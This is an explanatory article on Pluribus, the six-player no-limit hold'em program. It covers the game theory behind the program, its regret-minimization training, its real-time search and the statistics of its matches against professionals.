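# Pluribus: the superhuman six-player poker program trained for about $150

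## The task: beating professionals at six-player poker

Pluribus is a computer program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Noam Brown, of Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI Research, and Tuomas Sandholm, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, built it and described it in the journal *Science* in July 2019. Brown and Sandholm (2019) say that Pluribus plays better than elite human professionals, and that the computing for its base strategy, which it worked out before playing any humans, would have cost about $144 to rent.

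### The rules and the unit of measurement

The game is ordinary Texas hold'em, as described in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Each of the six players gets two private cards from a standard 52-card deck, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards then go face up on the table, followed by a second round of betting. A fourth shared card and then a fifth are added, each followed by another round. On each turn, a player folds (gives up the hand and any money already put in), calls (matches the largest contribution so far) or raises (puts in more than anyone else has). If all but one player fold, the remaining player takes the pot and need not show any cards. Otherwise the best five-card hand wins, with each player choosing from their two private cards and the five shared ones.

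Before any betting, one player must put in $50, the small blind, and the next must put in $100, the big blind. These roles rotate after each hand, so everyone pays in turn. "No-limit" means that a player can raise by any whole-dollar amount from $100 up to all the money in front of them. Every player starts every hand with $10,000. Brown and Sandholm reset the stacks, which would carry over in a normal cash game, so that they could treat each hand as a separate sample of the same game.

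Researchers measure winnings in mbb/game, thousandths of a big blind won per hand. Ten mbb/game equals one big blind per 100 hands, which at these stakes is $1 per hand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) write in *DeepStack* that professionals consider 50 mbb/game a sizable margin in the two-player game. Someone who folded every hand at a six-player table would pay $150 in blinds every six hands, losing 250 mbb/game.

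### Why hidden cards make poker unlike chess

Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning that players hold information that others cannot see, whereas both players in chess see the whole position. The value of a poker bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards, while a good chess move is good however often a player makes it. This difference, rather than size, separates poker from the board games that computers mastered earlier. Moravčík and colleagues put two-player no-limit hold'em at a little over 10^160 decision points and Go at about 10^170, and a program had already beaten a top professional at Go in 2016.

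A toy game called Kuhn poker illustrates this. Two players each put in one chip and get one card from a three-card deck of jack, queen and king. A player may bet one more chip, and if the other player calls, the higher card wins. Suppose the first player bets and the second player holds the queen. The pot now has three chips, and the second player must add one chip to call, so calling wins three chips against a jack and loses one against a king.

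If the first player bets only with the king, an opponent holding the queen should always fold, and the king never earns the extra chip. If the first player bets the jack as often as the king, the opponent should always call with the queen, because calling gains a chip on average. If the first player bets one jack for every three kings, the caller's gains and losses cancel, so calling and folding do equally well. The solution that *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tabulates has the same proportions, with the first player opening with a bet on the jack with any probability α up to one third, on the king with probability 3α, and never on the queen.

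So the bluffs make the strong hands profitable. Hold'em players face the same problem with 1,326 possible pairs of private cards and thousands of legal bet sizes. They also cannot solve one situation at a time, because the right play in each depends on their strategy for the rest of the game. In its announcement of Pluribus, Facebook AI (2019) contrasts this with chess, where one can work out an endgame without knowing anything about openings. Moravčík and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as recursive, because what an opponent's bet reveals about their cards depends on what they think your cards are, which depends on what your own bets have revealed.

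### Nash equilibrium with two players

Game theory's standard answer to the balancing problem is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. Against such a player, every option is equally likely to win, lose or tie, so no strategy can do better than break even on average.

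The same safety holds in every two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. If Alice plays her half of an equilibrium, she doesn't need to know anything about her opponent, Bob. By definition, he can do no better than to play his half, so if he plays anything else, he earns the same or less and Alice earns the same or more.

The guarantee holds only on average, and only if the seats are fair or the players swap them. In two-player Kuhn poker, the player who acts first loses an average of one eighteenth of a chip per hand even when both play perfectly, and swapping seats cancels this out. The strategy is also guaranteed only not to lose. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who picks at random breaks even against somebody who always plays rock, when always playing paper would win every time. This matters less than it seems to in a complicated game, because opponents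 make mistakes that the equilibrium player profits from.

Two programs had already beaten professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. DeepStack beat a pool of 33 professionals over 44,852 hands at the end of 2016 (Moravčík et al., 2017). Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm (2017) built before Pluribus, beat four two-player specialists over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

### Where the guarantee breaks

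If a third player, Candy, joins the table, Bob still cannot gain by deviating from the equilibrium, but the money he gives up may go to Candy, and his deviation may also cost Alice money. Alice was protected in the two-player game because Bob's loss had to be her gain, which is no longer true with three players.

A second problem is that a game can have many equilibria, and the players may not settle on the same one. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game. In the original version, from *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011), three sellers simultaneously choose where to set up on the beach of a round island, which has twelve spots numbered like a clock. Each seller earns a dollar for every spot of distance to the next stand on each side, so their earnings always total $24.

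Stands at 1, 5 and 9 o'clock earn $8 each, and no seller can do better by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium. Stands at 2, 6 and 10 are also an equilibrium, as are stands at 3, 7 and 11. Suppose Alice picks 1 o'clock from the first equilibrium, Candy picks 2 from the second, and Bob picks 3 from the third. Each has played an equilibrium strategy, but the combination is not an equilibrium, because Candy, in the middle, earns $2 and could earn $10 by moving to 8 o'clock. Alice and Bob earn $11 each.

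This is common. If each seller randomly picks one of the evenly spaced patterns and then a place in it, the three end up evenly spaced only once in 72 rounds on average. Zinkevich and colleagues calculate that with random choices, at least one seller falls below $6, which they call the safe value, in about 42% of rounds. In a trial tournament before their first competition, a program that never moved from its spot won against a variety of sophisticated programs.

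In a two-player zero-sum game none of this can happen. If Alice takes her strategy from one equilibrium and Bob takes his from another, the two strategies still form an equilibrium.

The same trouble turns up in poker, even though poker is not all about coordination as the Lemonade Stand Game is. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a family of equilibria for a version of Kuhn poker with three players and four cards. In that family, the second player can move money from the first player to the third by changing how often they bet with weak cards. The second player loses nothing by doing this, and all three players remain in equilibrium. At the extreme, the first player's losses rise by half, from 1/48 of a chip per hand to 1/32, and the first player can't prevent it. The paper also gives a case in which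 all three players use strategies from the family, but from different equilibria, and the second player ends up with less than they would have received in any of those equilibria.

The sums are tiny, about a hundredth of a chip per hand, which may suggest that poker is one of the milder cases. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) also suggests this. Its agent played one of the more robust of these equilibria and did well at three-player Kuhn poker, although there was no theoretical guarantee that it would.

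### Computing an equilibrium is hard too

Playing an equilibrium at a six-player table would also require finding one. Brown and Sandholm note that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and that zero-sum games with three players are at least as hard. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no decisions and whose payoff cancels the other two. The original players' choices and payoffs stay the same, so finding an equilibrium is no easier than before.

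Finding an approximate equilibrium is also hard in general. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and allow each player's payoff to fall up to ε short of what their best reply would earn. They prove that for any ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which no algorithm finds such a near-equilibrium in polynomial time. The proof relies on an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem. Two 2026 preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, report refutations of a better-known assumption of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis, but Deng and colleagues explain that these results do not directly contradict the assumption they need.

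These are worst-case results about games in general, and poker could well be easier than the worst case. Exact methods are still very far from solving it, though. In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) solved the four-card, three-player Kuhn game in under 17 seconds, while an earlier version of the method had not finished in 24 hours. That game has 48 information sets, which are decision points as they appear to a player who can't see the hidden cards. Three-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 5 × 10^17, according to Szafron and colleagues, and Pluribus had to play with six players and free bet sizes.

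Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported in July 2019 that, after Libratus won, Sandholm did not believe AI could do the same against more players. Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told the magazine that the two-player techniques had already done fairly well with three players, but that it was unclear whether they could reach the highest professional level.

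### What the authors counted as success

Brown and Sandholm responded by giving up equilibrium as the target. They argue that with six players, the aim should be a program that consistently beats human opponents in practice, including elite professionals, rather than any particular concept from game theory. Facebook AI adds that consistently beating humans in this way is what people commonly mean when they call a game-playing program superhuman.

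This seems a sensible choice, since nobody has a better theoretical target. But it makes "superhuman" an empirical claim about results against particular people over a particular number of hands, and such results can miss weaknesses that a proof would rule out. Moravčík and colleagues report testing four two-player programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including top entries from 2016, against an opponent designed to search for weaknesses. All four could be beaten by more than 3,000 mbb/game, at least four times what a player loses by folding every hand, though they had done well in matches. In a two-player game, researchers can at least measure how far a strategy is from unbeatable. At a six-player table, even an exact equilibrium can be beaten, so the evidence has to come almost entirely from match results.

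More players also make those results harder to interpret. In the Libratus paper, Brown and Sandholm gave two reasons for using two-player poker as the benchmark: it rules out collusion between opponents and "kingmaker" situations, in which a bad player makes a mediocre one look good. Both problems can arise in six-player poker.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper about Liar's Poker, points out that most players fold in the first betting round of no-limit hold'em, so a large share of hands become two-player contests. It is therefore unclear how well these programs would play if everyone stayed in. This hardly weakens the claim about six-player poker as people actually play it, since most players also fold early when human professionals play each other. But it is a reason to be careful about generalizing from a win at six-player poker to other games with many players.

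Human opponents can also learn. Brown and Sandholm mention that programs had recently beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat the programs as they gained experience. They suggest that this may have happened because the programs' methods do not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Pluribus's methods do not guarantee one in six-player poker either.

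## Computing the strategy and improving it during play

Pluribus computed its strategy in two stages, both using a simplified version of poker. First, the program played against copies of itself for eight days, starting with random moves and using no records of human games. This self-play produced a coarse strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. Then, during matches, Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first betting round and computed a finer strategy for the situations it reached after that.

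### Shrinking the game

The self-play method must store a number for every action at every decision point. Facebook AI notes that for full no-limit hold'em, this would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe. Pluribus therefore used abstraction, which shrinks the game by allowing only some bet sizes and treating similar hands as identical. Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe both simplifications in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

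At each decision point, the blueprint allows folding, calling and between one and 14 raise sizes, all of them fractions of the pot. Brown and Sandholm picked the sizes by hand, based on which ones earlier versions of the program had used often. The blueprint allows the most sizes in the first round, where Pluribus depends on it most. In the third and fourth rounds, the first raise can only be half the pot, the whole pot or all remaining chips, and later raises can only be the whole pot or all remaining chips.

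This leaves 664,845,654 possible action sequences, of which self-play reached 413,507,309, or 62%. For betting rounds after the first, the program set aside memory for a sequence only when self-play first reached it, which cut memory use by more than half.

In the first round, the blueprint treats each strategically different hand separately. The 1,326 possible pairs of private cards reduce to 169 types with no loss of information, because suits are interchangeable at that point. The two and six of spades, for example, play just like the two and six of hearts. The second, third and fourth rounds have about 1.3 million, 55 million and 2.4 billion distinct combinations of private and shared cards. A clustering algorithm sorts each of these rounds' combinations into 200 buckets, and Pluribus plays every hand in a bucket the same way. A bucket holds 6,434 combinations on average in the second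 round and about 12 million in the fourth. A nine-high straight and a ten-high straight may share a bucket, although one beats the other.

Such coarse buckets make a strategy easier to beat. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured this in a two-player version of hold'em that stops after the second betting round. A perfect opponent could win 284 mbb/game more against a strategy built with 200 buckets than against an equilibrium strategy, compared with 41 more when the strategy used 30,000 buckets. This suggests that Pluribus's blueprint had serious weaknesses for the second stage to repair.

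### Learning from regret

Pluribus computed the blueprint with Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). CFR is a self-play method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in past iterations. The Monte Carlo version deals random hands on each iteration because going through every possible hand would take too long.

On each iteration, the program picks one of the six players to update and deals a hand. Whenever that player has to act, the program plays out every allowed action. When another player has to act, it picks one action at random according to that player's current strategy. The program can explore what would have happened after each choice because it controls all six seats.

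The regret for an action is the difference between what the action was worth and what the current strategy earned on average. For action a on iteration t,

r_t(a) = v_t(a) − Σ_b σ_t(b) · v_t(b),

where v_t(a) is the value of the action and σ_t(b) is the probability with which the current strategy chooses action b. The program adds up these regrets over all iterations. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring actions whose total is negative. If no total is positive, it chooses among all actions equally.

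Suppose a player can fold, call or raise, and starts by choosing each a third of the time. Against opponents who also play at random, folding is worth 0, calling 60 and raising 150. The strategy earns 70 on average. Each action's regret is its value minus that average, so the regrets are −70, −10 and 80, and on the next iteration the player always raises. By then the opponents have improved, and the values are 0, 50 and −40. Always raising earns −40, so the regret is 40 for folding and 90 for calling.

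| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Iteration 1: value | 0 | 60 | 150 |
| Iteration 1: regret | −70 | −10 | 80 |
| Iteration 2: probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Iteration 2: value | 0 | 50 | −40 |
| Iteration 2: regret | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| Total regret, equal weights | −30 | 80 | 80 |
| Next strategy, equal weights | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Total regret, linear weights | 10 | 170 | 80 |
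| Next strategy, linear weights | 4% | 65% | 31% |

With equal weights, the player now calls half the time and raises half the time. Raising still looks as good as calling only because it did well against opponents who were playing at random. Linear CFR reduces this problem by counting the first iteration once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. In the example, the player then calls about twice as often as they raise. After 100 iterations, the first iteration makes up 1% of the total with equal weights but only about 0.02% with linear weights.

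Linear weighting can be much faster than equal weighting when some actions are disastrous. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give the example of a choice between gaining nothing, gaining 1 and losing 1,000,000. After one random iteration, the first two actions have regrets of about 333,333 and 333,334, because they are compared with an average that includes the huge loss. The program then needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the action that gains 1 with equal weights, but only 970 with linear weights. In their tests on two-player hold'em, linear weighting helped most when the pot was small compared with the chips players could still lose. It did poorly in Goofspiel, a card game that probably has no such disastrous mistakes.

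Pluribus used linear weighting only for the first 400 minutes of training. Every ten minutes, it scaled down everything it had accumulated, multiplying by 1/2 after ten minutes, by 2/3 after twenty, by 3/4 after thirty and so on. After 400 minutes, the benefit no longer justified the time the multiplications took.

Brown and Sandholm report that during this process Pluribus at first experimented with "limping", or just calling the big blind in the first round, and gradually dropped it for every player except the small blind. Professionals had long believed that only the small blind should limp.

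### Skipping bad actions

After 200 minutes, Pluribus also began pruning, which means skipping actions that had done extremely badly. In 95% of iterations, it skipped any action whose total regret was below −300,000,000, unless the action was in the last betting round or ended the hand immediately. In the other 5%, it explored every action.

Pruning makes each iteration faster and also improves the strategies for the buckets. The strategy for a bucket has to be a compromise between the thousands of hands in it. If good players would almost never reach the second round with many of its hands, pruning makes those hands come up only 5% as often in training, so the compromise fits the remaining hands better. This matters more with six players than with two, because good six-player strategies fold most hands early.

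An action that looks terrible against the weak strategies of early training may turn out to be good later, so 5% of iterations explore every action. Brown and Sandholm also stopped any regret from falling below −310,000,000, so that an action could recover fairly quickly once it started doing well.

### What self-play guarantees

In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies CFR produces converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the rate as O(1/√T) after T iterations, so running a hundred times as many iterations makes the error bound ten times smaller. This guarantee does not hold for six players.

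Brown and Sandholm point to two weaker guarantees that CFR has in any finite game. In the long run, it does as well on average as the best single strategy it could have used throughout training. It also eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and then any actions that become worse in this sense once those are gone. But the first guarantee only covers play against copies of the program, so we can infer little from it about how the strategy will do against people who play differently.

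CFR has still often worked well in games with more than two players. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) mentions that CFR had produced winning strategies for three-player hold'em in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) later tested CFR on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a very small poker game. Earlier researchers had run it for 100 million iterations and ended with a strategy from which some player could still gain 0.130 per game by deviating. In the 2023 experiment, all 30 runs reduced this possible gain to below 0.018 after 10,000 iterations. This is encouraging, but results from such a small game don't show how close Pluribus came to an equilibrium.

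There is no special theoretical reason to use the average strategy with six players, so Brown and Sandholm built the blueprint in a way that saved memory. They kept a running average only for the first betting round, starting after 800 minutes. For the later rounds, they saved the current strategy every 200 minutes and averaged these snapshots at the end. There must have been about fifty snapshots.

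### Why chess-style lookahead fails

A chess program improves its play during a game by looking ahead and estimating the value of each position where it stops. This method fails in poker, and Brown and Sandholm use Rock-Paper-Scissors to show why.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the first player chooses secretly before the second player chooses. The first player looks one move ahead and assumes the second player will follow the equilibrium strategy, choosing each option a third of the time. Rock, Paper and Scissors then all have a value of zero, so always playing Rock seems as good as anything else. But the second player could switch to always playing Paper, and then Rock would lose every time. The value of the position after Rock depends on how often the first player chooses Rock, so no single number can describe it.

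*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which any win or loss involving Scissors counts double. The equilibrium is now to play Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20%. Looking one move ahead still gives a value of zero for each move, so a program could not work out these probabilities from the values.

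The earlier two-player programs had found ways around this problem, but neither method suited six players. DeepStack estimated the value of a position from what both players believed about each other's cards, which required solving a huge number of practice situations in advance. Libratus searched only when it could reach the end of the hand. Facebook AI says the earlier techniques could not have handled six-player poker even with 10,000 times as much computation.

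### Four ways to play on

Pluribus instead stops searching at some point and lets every player still in the hand choose one of four continuation strategies to play from there: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, the program multiplies every folding probability by five and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

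For example, suppose the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%. Multiplying the folding figure by five changes the weights to 100, 50 and 30. Dividing each by their total, 180, gives about 56% folding, 28% calling and 17% raising. The version that leans towards raising would fold about 9% of the time, call 23% and raise 68%.

The search treats the choice of continuation strategy as one more action and uses CFR to work out what each player would choose. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, this is like letting the second player choose between "mostly Rock", "mostly Paper" and "mostly Scissors". A first player who always chose Rock would usually lose to "mostly Paper", so the search has to find a more balanced strategy. Players must make the same choice in all positions that look the same to them; otherwise they would be using information about cards they can't see.

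Four options allow many combined strategies because a player can choose differently with different cards and after different bets. Brown and colleagues calculate that ten options at each of 100 such points make 10^100 combined strategies. They also prove that with enough options, the method finds part of a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, as long as the searching player has followed an equilibrium up to that point. There is no such proof for four options and six players. All four options come from the blueprint, so they include its errors and leave out any bet size it lacks.

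Brown and colleagues tested the method in two-player poker with an earlier program, Modicum, which played against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Modicum lost by 57 mbb/game when it only followed its blueprint and by 10 when its search gave each stopping point a single value. It won by 6 when the search considered several continuation strategies for the opponent.

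In Modicum, only the opponent could choose among the continuation strategies. This gave the opponent too much power in the calculation and made the program play too defensively. Pluribus therefore lets the searching player choose among them too.

How far Pluribus looks ahead depends on the round. In the first round, it searches to the end of the round. In the second, if more than two players were in the hand when the round began, it stops at the start of the third round or right after the second raise, whichever comes first. In all other cases, it searches to the end of the hand. The search uses no buckets for the current round, where differences between hands matter most, so it can distinguish a nine-high straight from a ten-high one. It uses 500 buckets for each later round and typically considers no more than five raise sizes.

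### Reasoning about hidden cards

Pluribus doesn't know which cards the other players hold, so it starts its search from a set of probabilities, whereas a chess program can start from the position on the board. For every player, including itself, Pluribus tracks how likely each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards would seem to someone watching the table who can't see any private cards.

All pairs of private cards start equally likely, and the probabilities change as players act. If Pluribus's strategy always raises with a certain pair of aces and raises one time in twenty with a certain weak hand, then after a raise the aces are twenty times as likely as the weak hand. Pluribus makes these updates when a betting round ends, using the blueprint or, if it has already searched, the result of its latest search.

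Pluribus includes its own cards because the other players can't see them. In the Kuhn poker example, betting the king made money only because the same player sometimes bet the jack. So Pluribus first works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, balancing bluffs against strong hands, and then looks up the action for the hand it actually has.

Pluribus's search has a weakness because it assumes that opponents have played as Pluribus would have in their place. Researchers call this "unsafe" search because it can produce a very poor strategy if the assumption is false. In their 2017 paper, Brown and Sandholm show this with a coin-toss game. Alice sees how a coin lands and can either sell it or let Bob guess. Selling earns her $0.50 for heads and costs her $0.50 for tails. If Bob guesses, she loses $1 when he is right and wins $1 when he is wrong.

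Bob's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which holds Alice to an average of zero. But suppose he believes that Alice lets him guess three quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails. Then heads is more likely whenever he gets to guess, so a strategy computed by unsafe search would have him guess heads every time. Alice can then earn $0.75 on average by selling when the coin is heads and letting him guess only when it is tails.

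The same paper reports tests of unsafe search in nine simplified versions of two-player hold'em. In eight of them, it made the strategy much harder to beat. In one of those eight, for example, the amount a perfect opponent could win fell from 284 to 66 mbb/game. In the ninth version, that amount rose from 41 to 397. Safe methods with proven guarantees exist for two players, but Brown and Sandholm say these tend to do worse in actual matches than careful unsafe search. Unsafe search is also faster, because the program can ignore hands that a player would already have folded.

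Pluribus reduces the risk by always starting its search from the beginning of the current betting round, even if several players have acted since. This allows for opponents having played differently at any point in the round. In earlier two-player experiments, unsafe search also usually produced strategies that were hard to beat when it started right after new shared cards appeared. However, Pluribus keeps the probabilities fixed for actions it has already taken in the round with its actual hand. Otherwise, a new search might give those actions zero probability, and the resulting strategy for what to do next could be nonsense.

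### Unexpected bets

Human opponents can bet amounts that Pluribus's search didn't include. If an opponent bets $150 and the search included only $100 and $200, Pluribus adds $150 to its model and searches again from the start of the round.

The older solution was to round the bet to a nearby size and respond to that. In the 2017 paper, Brown and Sandholm tested both methods in simplified two-player hold'em, with a program that had not planned for bets of three quarters of the pot. A perfect opponent could gain 1,465 mbb/game against rounding, compared with 119 to 150 against the various forms of the new search.

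Pluribus still rounds some bets in the first betting round. It searches there only if a raise is more than $100 away from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain. The blueprint has many sizes for that round, so the rounding errors should usually be small. But with five or six players still in the hand, Pluribus rounds even raises that are far from any size in the blueprint, and a clever opponent might have been able to exploit this.

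### How much each technique saved

In the supplementary materials, Brown and Sandholm estimate what the main techniques saved.

| Technique | Alternative | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-limited search | Always searching to the end of the hand | At least 100,000 times less computation and memory |
| Linear weighting | Weighting all iterations equally | About 3 times faster |
| Pruning | Apparently, the pruning in earlier programs | About 2 times faster |
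| Unsafe search | Also computing strategies for hands with zero probability | About 4 times faster |

They explain that measuring each effect would have been too expensive, because no-limit poker involves so much luck that every test against humans would need a great many hands. The factor of three comes from experiments on parts of two-player hold'em. The two largest effects at least have a clear explanation, since every additional player multiplies the number of ways a hand can continue, and most players fold most of their hands. Even with two players, searching to the end of the game would have made the problem about 10,000 times larger in an experiment by Brown and colleagues.

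Linear weighting and pruning reduced the computation needed for the blueprint, while depth-limited and unsafe search reduced the computation during play, so it would be a mistake to multiply all four numbers together. The search also reduced the blueprint computation indirectly, because a program that can improve a coarse strategy during play doesn't need to compute a detailed one in advance.

### Pluribus did not learn from its opponents

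Pluribus improves on its blueprint during play through real-time search, not by studying the professionals and adjusting to them. Two accounts describe this search in ways that a reader could easily take to mean that Pluribus got better as the match went on. *Let's Read*, a forum post about the *Science* paper, says that the program adapts its blueprint during live play, and Dengler, in *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, writes that it improves the blueprint when playing against humans.

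Brown and Sandholm state that Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. Its search responds to the bets in the current hand, but it interprets every player's bets according to how Pluribus itself would have played. When the next hand begins, the program again treats all 1,326 pairs of cards a player could hold as equally likely, and it carries nothing over from earlier hands.

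Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for not trying to exploit opponents. Outside of small games, existing techniques for finding an opponent's weaknesses need far more hands than a human does, and a player who changes strategy to exploit somebody usually becomes exploitable too. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, describes CFR programs as conservative players that don't exploit mistakes as a human would. If an opponent folded far too often, a human professional would start bluffing that player more, but Pluribus would keep bluffing at the same rate.

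## Testing whether Pluribus was better than the professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, five professionals played at a table with one copy of the program. In the other, one professional played against five copies. Every professional had won more than $1 million playing poker.

### Five professionals and one Pluribus

Thirteen professionals took part in the five-human match. They included Greg Merson, the 2012 World Series of Poker Main Event champion, and Linus Loeliger. According to Facebook AI, many consider Loeliger the best six-player no-limit hold'em player in the world. The match lasted 12 days and 10,000 hands, and five of the available professionals played each day. Each human kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn that player's habits without knowing who it was. Brown and Sandholm made no effort to hide which player was Pluribus.

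Players could take as long as they wanted over each decision. They usually played several tables at once, and at four tables they played about 180 hands an hour. Brown and Sandholm told them not to use software for help, collude or try to identify each other.

The humans shared $50,000, an average of $1 per player per hand. A player with a luck-adjusted win rate of X mbb/game earned $(1 + 0.005X) per hand, with X limited to between −120 and 120, so pay ranged from $0.40 to $1.60. Winning an extra 10 mbb/game raised a player's pay by five cents per hand, compared with $1 in a real game with a $100 big blind. The incentive was about the same as in a game with a $5 big blind, which is small for people who have won millions.

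Paterson and Sanders (2025), who built their own poker program, argue in *Playing the Player* that people who aren't risking their own money may gamble wildly in tests like this, especially when they have fallen behind and want a prize for beating the machine. This objection seems weak here, because nobody knew the adjusted scores until the experiment was over and pay rose steadily with winnings. It is more plausible that some players concentrated less than they would have for serious money, in which case the result would somewhat overstate Pluribus's advantage.

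### One professional and five copies

Chris Ferguson, the 2000 Main Event champion, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They played at home on their own schedules, again with no time limit. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better against the program received another $2,000. Neither knew who the other was or how the other was doing. The copies could not team up against the human, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are. Loeliger later played 5,000 hands in the same format, finishing after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper.

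The two formats have different weaknesses. With five humans at the table, one player's bad play could decide the result in Pluribus's favor. That can't happen when one human plays five copies of Pluribus, and someone who played exactly like Pluribus would break even on average. But the copies all follow the same strategy, and as in the Lemonade Stand Game, a player with a different but equally sound strategy might do badly against opponents who share one convention. A program that wins in both formats is probably better at poker than its opponents.

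### The results

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's lead (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Ferguson and Elias together | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | about 0.31 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error that luck causes in the estimate. The one-tailed p-value is the probability that a program with no real advantage would do at least this well by luck. Brown and Sandholm counted p-values below 0.05 as significant. Facebook AI reports that Loeliger lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.0, and the p-value in the table follows from those two numbers.

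Facebook AI also gives a p-value of 0.021 for the five-human match, while the *Science* paper gives 0.028, probably because Facebook AI included 13 hands that the humans played beyond the planned number. Brown and Sandholm left these hands out of their analysis but say that including them would raise the win rate to 50.9 mbb/game, which gives a p-value of 0.021 if the standard error stays the same. So those 13 hands added about 33 big blinds to Pluribus's total, even after the adjustment for luck.

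The three solo players, including Loeliger, lost an average of 23 mbb/game. But the 95% interval for Loeliger, who has perhaps the strongest reputation in this format, runs from a loss of 25 to a gain of 15, so the result doesn't show whether Pluribus is better than he is. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on poker-playing language models, likewise describes Pluribus as having defeated professionals "though one top professional finished roughly even".

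The individual results from the five-human match are even less conclusive. The most frequent participant played 9,121 hands and finished 141.8 mbb/game ahead, with a standard error of 85.8. Another lost 492.5 mbb/game over 488 hands, with a standard error of 515.4. Brown and Sandholm warn against drawing conclusions about any individual. According to the table, five of the 13 players played 70% of the humans' hands, so the match mostly tested Pluribus against those five.

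### How AIVAT removes luck

All of Pluribus's results above were calculated using AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the luck from poker results without biasing the average. It starts with the chips a player won and makes three kinds of adjustment.

One of AIVAT's corrections is for luck in the cards. Suppose one shared card is still to come, and it has a one in four chance of completing Pluribus's hand. AIVAT uses a rough estimate, made in advance, that the hand is worth $900 if the card completes it and −$100 if it doesn't. Before the card is dealt, the hand's estimated value is ¼ × 900 − ¾ × 100 = $150. If the card completes the hand, luck has added $750 to that value, so AIVAT subtracts $750 from Pluribus's result. If it doesn't, AIVAT adds $250.

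Now suppose that Pluribus really wins $1,000 when the card comes and loses $120 when it doesn't:

| | Card comes (1 in 4) | Card doesn't come (3 in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | +$1,000 | −$120 | +$160 |
| Adjusted, using estimates of $900 and −$100 | +$250 | +$130 | +$160 |
| Adjusted, using estimates of $500 and −$100 | +$550 | +$30 | +$160 |

The adjusted results are much closer together, but their average is still $160 because the adjustments average zero. The poor estimates in the last row remove less of the luck, but their adjustments also average zero. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is true for any fixed set of estimates.

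AIVAT treats Pluribus's own random choices in the same way. If Pluribus bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, whether it bluffs on a particular occasion is also luck, and the odds are known. For a card or an action a* that came up, the adjusted result is

v̂ − ṽ(a*) + Σ_a σ(a) · ṽ(a),

where v̂ is the actual result, ṽ(a) is the estimated value of each possibility and σ(a) is its probability. The method can't do this for the humans' decisions, because nobody knows the probabilities with which they choose.

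Finally, AIVAT averages over the cards Pluribus might have held. Suppose Pluribus calls a bet and loses $500, but would have called equally often with two other hands that would each have won $500. The opponent can't see Pluribus's cards, so would have acted the same way in all three cases. AIVAT therefore counts the average, a gain of $167. AIVAT can do this because Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand before it acts.

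For the solo matches, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted the copy's result from the human's. This reduces the effect of luck without favoring either side, because the copy plays against identical programs and should break even on average. It removes more luck when the human plays more like Pluribus, which may explain why Loeliger's standard error is only half as large as the others'.

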